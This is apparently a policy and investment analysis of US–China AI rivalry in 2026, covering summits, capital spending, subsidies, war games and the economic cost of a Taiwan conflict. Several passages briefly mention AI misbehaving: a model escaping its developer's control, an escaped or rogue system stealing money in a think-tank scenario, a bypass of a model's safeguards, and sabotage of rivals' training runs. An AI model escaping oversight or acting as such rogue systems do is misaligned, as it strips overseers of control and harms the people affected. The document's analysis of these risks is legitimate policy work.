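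Both governments use the phrase "strategic stability", but they want different things from it. According to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima (2026), Trump hopes to open China's market to American business, while Xi wants a predictable relationship in which Washington doesn't obstruct China's rise. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) similarly interprets China as trying to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, China might value coordination partly because it helps a follower catch up, and the United States might limit coordination to ordinary goods for the same reason.

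### How much coordination exists by December 2026

The new commitments on AI are modest. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than their countries' earlier pledge on nuclear weapons, but neither limits AI's capability. The new agreement would also be very hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

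Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Companies cannot work out what these guardrails would cost until the governments define them.

If a model escaped its developer's control or an automated attack hit a power grid, one government could use the AI incident channel to tell the other that it had not intended the harm. This could reduce the danger of retaliation. The channel would not reveal a secret project, so it does little to provide the early detection that a pause requires in the formal models.

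Leading US AI companies signed the White House Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit ended. Its commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. No Chinese company takes part. The audits might make accidents less likely, but in Gan's model they would not slow a race.

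Some company leaders have proposed limits on AI development itself. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it.

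This is the closest the industry has come to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. By publishing its figures, Anthropic has also taken a small step towards letting rivals see each other's progress. But the companies have not agreed on a limit, and a limit on American labs alone would leave Chinese labs free to catch up.

| Feature | Position in December 2026 | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|
| Access to inputs and markets | A temporary truce on trade and minerals, tighter rules on advanced chips | Hard race for AI, coordinated competition for ordinary goods |
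| Agreed limits | A pledge on military decisions, none on capability or speed | Hard race |
| Channels for incidents | An agreed channel and a regular dialogue | Coordinated competition, if they work |
| The state's role in firms | Voluntary American commitments, with private firms still setting their own aims | Between the two |
| Belief about arriving first | American officials insist on keeping the lead, while China seeks time to catch up | Hard race, less clearly for China |

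The two countries have therefore moved towards coordination in their diplomacy, but not in the market that matters most to AI chip makers. Suppliers of farm goods or aircraft could reasonably expect higher sales after the 2026 summits. Nvidia could expect fewer sudden shocks from a trade war, but it had less access to Chinese customers after the November rule than before.

Even the calmer trade relationship depends on short extensions of a truce. The truce expires in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance, and AsiaOne reports that its future would probably depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A company that relies on Chinese minerals or customers and starts building a factory now can't know which rules will apply when the factory opens.

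## How much AI spending depends on state rivalry

American and Chinese technology companies kept building data centres while their governments tightened, suspended and rewrote the rules. If the rivalry eased, AI suppliers would lose few orders if the companies are building mainly to serve customers, but more if they are building because governments want to win a race. We can't observe AI investment without the rivalry, but we can compare what companies spend with what governments pay them, and check whether spending plans changed when relations between the two countries changed.

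### What American and Chinese companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Not all of this spending is on AI. About a third of Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division, AWS.

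The best estimate for China comes from the research firm Rhodium Group, which expects 13 listed companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). The credit-rating agency Moody's reached a similar figure (summarised in Caixin Global 2026).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion (four companies) | $139 billion (13 companies) |
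| Moody's forecast for 2026 | Over $785 billion (six companies) | $140–165 billion |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue from AI models | About ten times China's (OpenAI and Anthropic alone) | $10.7 billion |

Rhodium Group puts China's build-out in 2026 at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, which means American companies are spending five to seven times as much. For 2025, its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a ratio of ten to one. Chinese spending doubled, but American spending grew almost as quickly, so most of the apparent narrowing probably comes from differences in which companies and costs each estimate includes.

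### Commercial reasons and strategic reasons

Executives explain their spending in commercial terms. Amazon told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, 2026). Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence when Amazon and Google presented their results. But executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about customers rather than geopolitics, so these statements are weak evidence of their motives.

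The four companies' spending is growing faster than their income. In the year to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Of three possible reasons for a company to accept this, only the expectation of government support depends on a rival state. The other two are that it expects demand to grow and that it fears losing ground to another company.

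The timing of changes in companies' spending plans provides a rough test of how much they depend on state rivalry. In January 2026 the four companies' plans for the year totaled at least $640 billion. By July, after the friendly summit in Beijing, the total had risen to $720–745 billion. It barely changed in October, after the Washington summit. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta raised the low end of its range. Warmer diplomacy didn't reduce American investment, though the test would be more convincing if the summits had also limited AI development or reopened the Chinese market for advanced chips.

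Chinese companies reacted more clearly to a harder race and, perhaps unexpectedly, raised the possibility of investing less. Three days after the American rule on foreign data centres, Alibaba's chief executive told analysts that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports the remark and Alibaba's new forecast that its cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the next year.

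Investors had expected more than 50 per cent, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). Alibaba thinks it can return to that rate in 2028, once it has enough chips of its own design. Tencent expects little damage to its cloud revenue because Chinese chips can already handle users' requests efficiently. The rule may therefore delay Chinese spending more than it reduces it, though a hard race seems to have led at least one of China's largest AI investors to plan to build less.

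### Are the two countries racing towards the same thing?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes the assumption of many American advocates of a race that China is trying to build AGI first. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and in its latest five-year plan China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under the central control that a state-led AGI project would need.

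Kulacki (2025) makes a similar case in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He relies largely on an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who said that interest in AGI was not driving Communist Party policy or most investment decisions. One expert's impression is weak evidence, but other sources support it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors, so that wide use helps them improve.

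CSIS agrees that the two countries' strategies differ but doubts that China is already ahead in putting AI to use. In 2024 China had five times as many factory robots as the United States. Yet Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese.

China's aims may also reflect its limited money and computing power. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese laboratories such as Zhipu and DeepSeek still want to build AGI, and that leading Chinese developers repeatedly say their main handicap is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." If American chip controls were looser and foreign money returned, these companies might spend more on the most advanced models. Coordinated competition could then raise Chinese AI investment, and some of the extra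 orders would go to American suppliers.

### Who profits from talk of a race

American companies have cited the race with China when asking for contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. The publication Transformer describes several cases. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in support of every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

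The belief that the US is in an AI race with China can support opposite policies on exports. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A politician who accepts that there is a race still has to decide whether to restrict exports.

Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls.

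It accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. A threat can be real even if people make money by describing it. China could use AI in its armed forces or to break into computer networks without pursuing AGI. In response to American chip controls, it has already restricted exports of germanium, a metal used in the fibre-optic cables that connect data centres. The evidence about China's plans weakens the claim that both countries are racing towards the same goal, but it is little help in judging whether they threaten each other's security.

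Whether governments act on the belief that they are in an AI race matters more to an investor than whether that belief is true, because each chip ban or military contract gives the rival government a reason to respond.

### What governments pay

States can raise AI companies' returns by buying from them, subsidising them, lending to them, taking shares in them or regulating them less. The table compares some of the largest American and foreign payments with the four companies' capital spending for 2026, taken as $730 billion.

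| Channel | Example | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contracts | Pentagon awards to four AI developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Military contracts | Palantir | Up to $10 billion | 1.4% |
| Military contracts | Large technology firms, 2018–2022 | About $53 billion | 7.3% |
| Purchases for national AI systems | Nvidia's forecast for the year to January 2026 | Over $20 billion | 2.7% |
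| Subsidies | American grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act | $39 billion | 5.3% |
| Loans and guarantees | Two Energy Department deals, 2025 | $2.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Equity stakes | Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 1.2% |
| Lighter regulation | No reliable estimate | | |

All this money adds up to less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Most of it is spread over several years, so the yearly amount is well below a tenth of their planned spending. At their current pace, the four companies spend as much as the Pentagon's four AI awards combined in about ten hours.

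The rivalry explains only part of these payments. Congress passed the CHIPS Act partly to reduce dependence on factories in Taiwan. The Energy Department's $1.6 billion guarantee for power lines and $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor will serve ordinary electricity users as well as data centres. Many governments that want their own AI systems distrust the United States as well as China. But the table leaves out classified contracts and the tax credits for chip factories, which could be worth as much as the grants.

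Lighter regulation could be worth more than all the payments, because it affects every product a company sells. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. That suggests donors expect a large benefit from lighter regulation, but companies also lobby against regulation in industries with no foreign rival.

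Government money matters much more in China. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a national chip fund that raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in its third round in 2024. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two Chinese ministries set up a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Within a year Beijing added a venture fund of 100 billion yuan that supports AI among other industries.

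By one estimate, the Chinese government supplied $56 billion of the $98 billion that China invested in AI in 2025, or 57 per cent. That leaves $42 billion for all other investors, but Moody's puts the capital spending of China's leading technology companies alone at about $65 billion that year. Using Moody's figure for company spending, the government's share would be about 46 per cent. The share has probably fallen since, because company spending doubled in 2026.

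China would still subsidise AI without an American rival. It used similar funds to build its solar panel and electric car industries. Its chip funds are more likely to depend on the rivalry, since Chinese companies would have less need for domestic chips if they could rely on foreign ones.

### Investment in defence start-ups

Private investors have also put money into military technology because they expect governments to buy it. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. She puts total private defence investment in 2025 at over $48 billion.

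Neither figure is reliable. Bego cites a report by the data company PitchBook dated 5 August 2025, which can't have recorded investment up to October, let alone the full year. One total is also six times the other, presumably because it includes established companies and other kinds of deal. Bego also overstates JPMorgan Chase's planned investment in American security. She gives it as $10 billion a year, but the bank announced direct investments of up to $10 billion in total.

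The direction is probably right, since governments, particularly in Europe, have increased their military budgets. But defence start-ups remain a small part of AI investment. Bego puts the largest American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $300 billion or more in 2025. The $7.7 billion would be under 3 per cent of that. The $48 billion would be about 16 per cent, though much of it had little to do with AI.

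### Could governments keep the boom going?

Bego also argues that rivalry could prolong spending that markets would otherwise cut. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would have more reason to present their products as national assets and look for government customers. Governments might then treat the largest companies as too important to fail and pay part of the cost of building data centres.

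Governments have supported strategic manufacturers before. The British Admiralty subsidised its armour makers in the 1920s, and the American government bought almost a tenth of the struggling chip maker Intel in August 2025. But rescuing one chip maker costs much less than supporting the whole industry. If the four largest American spenders cut their plans by a fifth, the government would need about $146 billion a year to fill the gap, more than 16 times the price of its Intel stake. Bego herself notes that military demand is too small to offset the spending on AI, and that Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan announced at the White House in January 2025, now appears dormant.

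David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any developer that failed. The US government might decide otherwise in a crash, particularly if it believed that China was about to take the lead.

Shareholders might gain little from a government rescue. The American government received new Intel shares at below the market price, which diluted existing shareholders' stakes. A state that wants to preserve computing capacity can keep data centres running under new owners, so investing in a strategic industry may not protect shareholders from losses.

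### Lost customers and foreign investors

State support in a hard race comes with restrictions that can cost companies more than the support is worth. Four people familiar with the plans said Tencent might move up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia products to Chinese suppliers (EconoTimes, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending*, 2026). TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) also describes the shift. The companies were still waiting for details of the American rules, so the amounts could change.

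American companies can lose customers in friendly countries too. Bego expects more governments to pay a "sovereignty premium" for technology that a foreign power can't switch off. The European satellite company Eutelsat, for example, won orders in 2025 from buyers worried about relying on Starlink, although Starlink's network is far more advanced. A hard race may therefore help smaller suppliers in Europe and Asia take business from the American market leaders.

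Chinese start-ups have lost much of their foreign funding. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. American limits on investment in Chinese technology contributed to the fall, but so did China's 2021 crackdown on its internet companies.

State investors have replaced some of the foreign capital, but they are less patient. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. The founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. Having to raise money this way increases a start-up's required return in the valuation formula, whatever happens to its profits.

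### Anthropic's disputes with its own government

A government that sees AI as a strategic asset may also try to control how companies sell it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company and its products a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said the government had historically reserved this label for adversaries of the United States and had never publicly applied it to an American company. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

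In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both offline, Fortune (2026) reports. Rhodium Group says that officials acted after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the shutdown affected every user, including Americans. The shutdown also made some companies and governments more interested in open models, whose developers can't withdraw them.

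The Pentagon dispute is a clear case of state pressure on a company, since a court found that the government had retaliated. It is a weaker example of the effects of rivalry with China, because the two sides disagreed about what a supplier may forbid its customer to do, and could have done so without a foreign competitor. The export restriction is more closely connected to that rivalry, because the government treated access by foreigners as a danger in itself. Both cases show that political favour can be unreliable. The Pentagon had given Anthropic one of its four AI awards less than a year before it called the company a risk.

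In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the risks connected with China. New American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China, and Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models. Strict regulation in Western countries could also let competitors elsewhere develop faster.

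Anthropic's prospectus also covers the hazard in the formal models, warning investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they rarely attach probabilities. Investors can see from the prospectus which dangers Anthropic considers worth disclosing, but they can't use it to tell whether the yearly hazard is 0.5 per cent or 2 per cent.

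### Who would have too much capacity if the rivalry eased?

American companies have committed to pay for much that they don't yet use, and they would still owe most of this money if demand fell. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin. Moody's found that the six largest American companies had signed more than $820 billion of data centre leases that had not started.

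Direct government demand is small enough for other customers to replace. If an easing of tensions removed 7 per cent of the demand for data centres, and the remaining demand grew by 40 per cent a year, as Amazon expects at AWS, the gap would close in less than three months. A sharp fall in commercial demand, or an agreement to limit computing power, would do much more damage.

Wang reports that many data centres built in China since 2023 have stood empty or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that developers have abandoned more than 100 projects. Local governments had rushed to fund the same industries at once. Similarly, about 400 of 500 new electric car companies closed after subsidies began to shrink. The survivors became strong exporters, but investors in most of the others presumably lost their money.

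Chinese chip makers have the most to lose from better relations. Some of their customers would probably go back to Nvidia if both governments allowed it. Like the British armour works after 1922, their newest factories could lose much of their value within a few years of opening. But a harder race could close foreign markets to the robots and other devices that use Chinese chips. Rhodium Group warns that China could then be left with factories that make more than it can sell.

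## War games, expert scenarios and the risk of war over Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war over the island could stop production altogether. This has never happened, so researchers can't use past share prices to estimate how much investors would lose. They have instead asked people to act out AI races, modelled the economic damage from a conflict, and written scenarios of how the next few years might go.

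### Forty-three simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The players included students, think-tank researchers, and staff of AI companies and insurers. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

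Each turn covers two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what follows, often by rolling dice. A team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and the story ends badly if any team's system is unsafe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly give frequencies in words.

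| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Technology companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed through their companies | Most games |
| Companies and governments formed national blocs | Typically |
| The side in second place attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" |
| China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
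| A country used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Rivals agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | Few games |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

The side in second place often attacked because it feared living under its rival's AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a successful agreement must guarantee that both systems of government can survive, whoever finishes first. This resembles Tan's proposal to share the prize, since both would reduce what a state loses by coming second and so give it less reason to attack.

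Rivals often began negotiating only near the end of the game and usually ran out of time. The best results came when they had built trust over several years and agreed on strict checks.

Some patterns in the game would matter to shareholders. Teams stole each other's models and research secrets so often that a lead in AI could disappear in a single turn. Governments also tried to take control of AI companies near the end of the game. China usually succeeded, while American companies more often became partners of their government and kept the final decision about deployment. No team represents investors, so the game can't show what shareholders would receive if a government took over their company.

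### What the games can and cannot show

The frequencies of outcomes in these games aren't probabilities of real events. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in, and they made AI progress faster in the games than they expected it to be in reality. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it wants to cheat, which may give some players the idea. The facilitators completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others.

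Players who know that the game is about to end may also act recklessly on the last turn because, unlike real governments, they have no reason to fear retaliation.

Most players came from Europe or the United States. They tended to portray China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety, but their portrayal is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

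War games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. For example, two governments might agree to pause AI development and inspect each other's data centres thoroughly, but one could still steal the other's AI model and finish it elsewhere. The formal models of inspection leave out that kind of theft.

### Would a faster race be safer?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked specialists whether a race to AGI could lead to war. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) give conflicting answers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

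Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess what its rival can do and might guess wrong. A faster race could therefore be safer, if it were also more transparent. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make it much easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons.

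Both arguments depend on how much rivals would reveal while racing. If they kept their progress secret, a faster race would shorten the uncertain period but make misjudgement more likely during it. AI companies already hide some of their progress, which supports Brundage's view. Kreps's argument is still a reason for caution about slowing the race, because a slower race without inspections would give governments more years in which to misread each other.

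James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of the defender's weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

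Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An exaggerated claim about a new AI system could therefore raise the risk of war that investors face, whether or not the system worked.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by running it on different hardware. Members could charge governments higher prices and sell in markets closed to others. As with the 1986 chip agreement, suppliers in the cartel might profit at the expense of customers and excluded competitors.

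### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain a race. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expected this response would have less reason to race.

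The cost to investors would depend on the method of attack. Corrupting a training run would waste the developer's time and computing power but leave its chips intact. An attack on the power supply could shut down a data centre for weeks, and a missile could destroy it. The project closest to success would face the greatest threat, so the risk to a developer would rise just as its shareholders expected their largest gains.

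For the threat to work, a state has to know roughly how far its rival has got. If it overestimates the rival's progress, it might attack a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers. Mueller adds that a state may struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack or a covert act of sabotage, which weakens the threat of retaliation. He says a state can also try to prevent attacks by protecting and hiding its facilities, or by offering its rival transparency or shared technology so that attacking looks worse than leaving things as they are.

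Hiding facilities may protect them, but it makes an agreement harder to check. Sharing technology could reduce the leader's profits, though its shareholders might accept that in return for a lower risk of losing the data centres.

### What a conflict over Taiwan would cost

A hard race could make a war over Taiwan more likely by making Taiwanese chips more valuable to both armed forces. Export controls may also give China less to lose if fighting destroyed the island's chip factories, since Chinese companies can't buy the best AI chips made there. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses this argument to explain why China might blockade or invade the island.

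The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks the most likely cause of an invasion would be a belief in Beijing that Taiwan was about to make its separation permanent. Cooperation on AI could reduce one source of tension without settling Taiwan's status.

Bloomberg Economics models five paths for the next five years. The figures are changes in GDP in the first year, in per cent.

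| Path | World | United States | China | Taiwan | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6 | −6.6 | −11 | −40 | Low for now |
| Blockade lasting a year | −5.3 | −3.2 | −8.9 | −12.5 | Low |
| Higher tension | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | No figure | Most likely |
| No change | – | – | – | – | Unlikely to last |
| Lasting peace | No figure | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain | Highly unlikely |

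Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year through chip shortages, lost trade and financial panic. Losing Taiwan's factories would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data, and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that manufacturers that need chips would cut their output by the same percentage as the chip supply falls. In this scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely.

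These estimates of losses could be too high, because Bloomberg Economics assumes for simplicity that the war lasts a year, although it considers a few months plausible. It also expects a blockade to be broken or lifted in much less than a year. The estimates could also be too low, because the model leaves out Chinese bans on mineral exports, assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons, and may understate how far AI shares would fall. If every industry that depends on chips stopped production, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent of GDP.

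The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a Rhodium Group estimate that a year-long blockade would cost industries that use Taiwanese chips about $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg Economics' figure for a blockade works out much higher, at about $5.9 trillion, partly because it includes damage to trade, financial markets and other industries. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz after the Iran war began. The closure cut off oil, gas and fertiliser, and led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible global recession.

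Some companies would lose proportionally far more than the economy as a whole. Bloomberg Economics reports that Apple could lose over 90 per cent of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes the processors it needs. The ten largest customers of TSMC, Taiwan's main chip maker, had a combined market value of $14 trillion. A 1 per cent fall in their shares would cost investors $140 billion, more than the New York Fed's estimate of the combined losses for all suppliers affected by Entity List announcements from 2010 to 2022.

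Existing chips in data centres far from the fighting might become more valuable, since nobody could replace them. The data centres' owners would still need customers who could pay, and companies that had borrowed to build new data centres could be left without chips to put in them. In *Intelligence Rising*, supply disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it, but a delay of a few years could bankrupt a developer.

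### Do share prices already reflect the risk of war?

Even a small chance of war could make a large difference to a company's value. In the earlier valuation example, a 2 per cent chance each year of losing half the company would be equivalent to adding one percentage point to the hazard rate, and would reduce the company's value from 182 to 154. Investors may already have lowered chip makers' share prices for this reason, but no study seems to have separated the effect of the risk of a Taiwan war from other influences on those prices.

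Market reactions to particular events give only hints of how investors judge the risk of war. On 2 August 2022, as Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, travelled to Taiwan, TSMC's shares fell by 2.4 per cent and Taiwan's main index by 1.6 per cent (Fortune, 2022). Investors may have thought war unlikely or already allowed for the risk. CSIS's *Scared Strait*, which tested how investors and companies would respond to crises over Taiwan, concludes that they have priced in or planned for some of the risk since that visit.

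Chang, Chiang and colleagues, in *Geo-political Risks and Foreign Institutional Investors*, studied how Taiwanese shares reacted to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which made many people think about Taiwan. Shares with high foreign ownership fell about 0.4 percentage points more than those with low foreign ownership. Almost all of the difference came from shares that were especially risky or easy to sell, so foreign investors may have been reducing risk in general, as they do in many crises. The sample also covers all industries, not just those related to AI.

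*Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* finds that chip-focused funds with exposure to Taiwan have a greater risk of extreme losses than diversified funds. The 2026 paper links the greater risk to the chip funds' concentration in technology and to sector-wide shocks, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from a possible war.

Investors can use options to insure against a fall in a share price. In July 2025, insurance against a fall in TSMC's shares was at its cheapest since January compared with bets on a rise, according to Bloomberg's *Options Traders Bet TSMC Shares Will Extend Gains After Results* (2025). TSMC was about to report its results, so the prices probably reflected hopes for its profits more than views about China.

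Option prices may also understate the danger because investors doubt that options would protect them in a war. Fund managers in Metrobank's *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* think there may be no way to hedge against an actual war, only against market falls caused by fear of one. An option is worth little if exchanges close or the seller can't pay. An investor who takes the risk seriously may sell their shares instead, as Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway did with most of its TSMC stake, partly because of geopolitical tension. Such sales leave the shares with people who worry less about war.

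### AI funding in the published scenarios

Bloomberg Economics describes the likelihood of its five paths only in words. CFG offers its five AI scenarios as starting points for planning, without probabilities. Each scenario has two endings, and three of the five are the most useful for comparing rivalry with cooperation.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | What happens to AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data run short, AI agents stay unreliable and the trade war continues | Private money for huge data centres dries up. AI shares then crash, or a breakthrough revives them |
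| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development, safety work falls behind and an escaped AI system alarms the public | Governments pay for safety research. Later a few licensed companies prosper, or a ban on releasing stronger models stays in force |
| Arms race | Both governments think AI will decide military power, and neither can check what the other is doing | States pay for secret projects. Later a war destroys Taiwan's chip factories, or a truce restricts commercial AI |

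Rivalry has opposite effects on funding in CFG's Plateau and Arms race scenarios. In Plateau, geopolitical tension makes investors more cautious and raises the cost of building data centres, while the armed forces come to see AI as one priority among many. In Arms race, AI proves so useful for hacking and warfare that governments spend whatever they think they need. The effect of a hard race on investment may therefore depend on how well the technology works.

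Events have already diverged from CFG's Plateau scenario, in which American investment stalls in 2026. Investment actually grew rapidly that year. The United States and China have also not followed the Arms race scenario, in which both governments bring their leading developers into secret state projects during 2026. American developers still raise most of their own money and sell to the public. In Diplomacy, the two presidents set up an AI hotline only after a rogue system steals about $140,000, whereas the real governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

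Cooperation is not always good for investors in these stories. In the better ending of Diplomacy, researchers learn to detect deceptive AI, and governments then license a few companies, which pay a 25 per cent tax but face little competition. Economic growth in rich countries rises to 4 or 5 per cent a year. In the other ending, the two governments ban the release of stronger models without solving the safety problem, so companies keep paying for research that they can't sell.

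The truce in "Arms race" is worse for business. China blockades Taiwan, and both sides threaten to escalate before agreeing to pause some military AI programmes. Inspectors then can't reliably tell serving customers from secretly training a model, so governments restrict commercial AI as well, and markets crash. Unless governments develop better inspection methods before a crisis, an agreement that prevents a war could still wipe out much of the value of AI companies.
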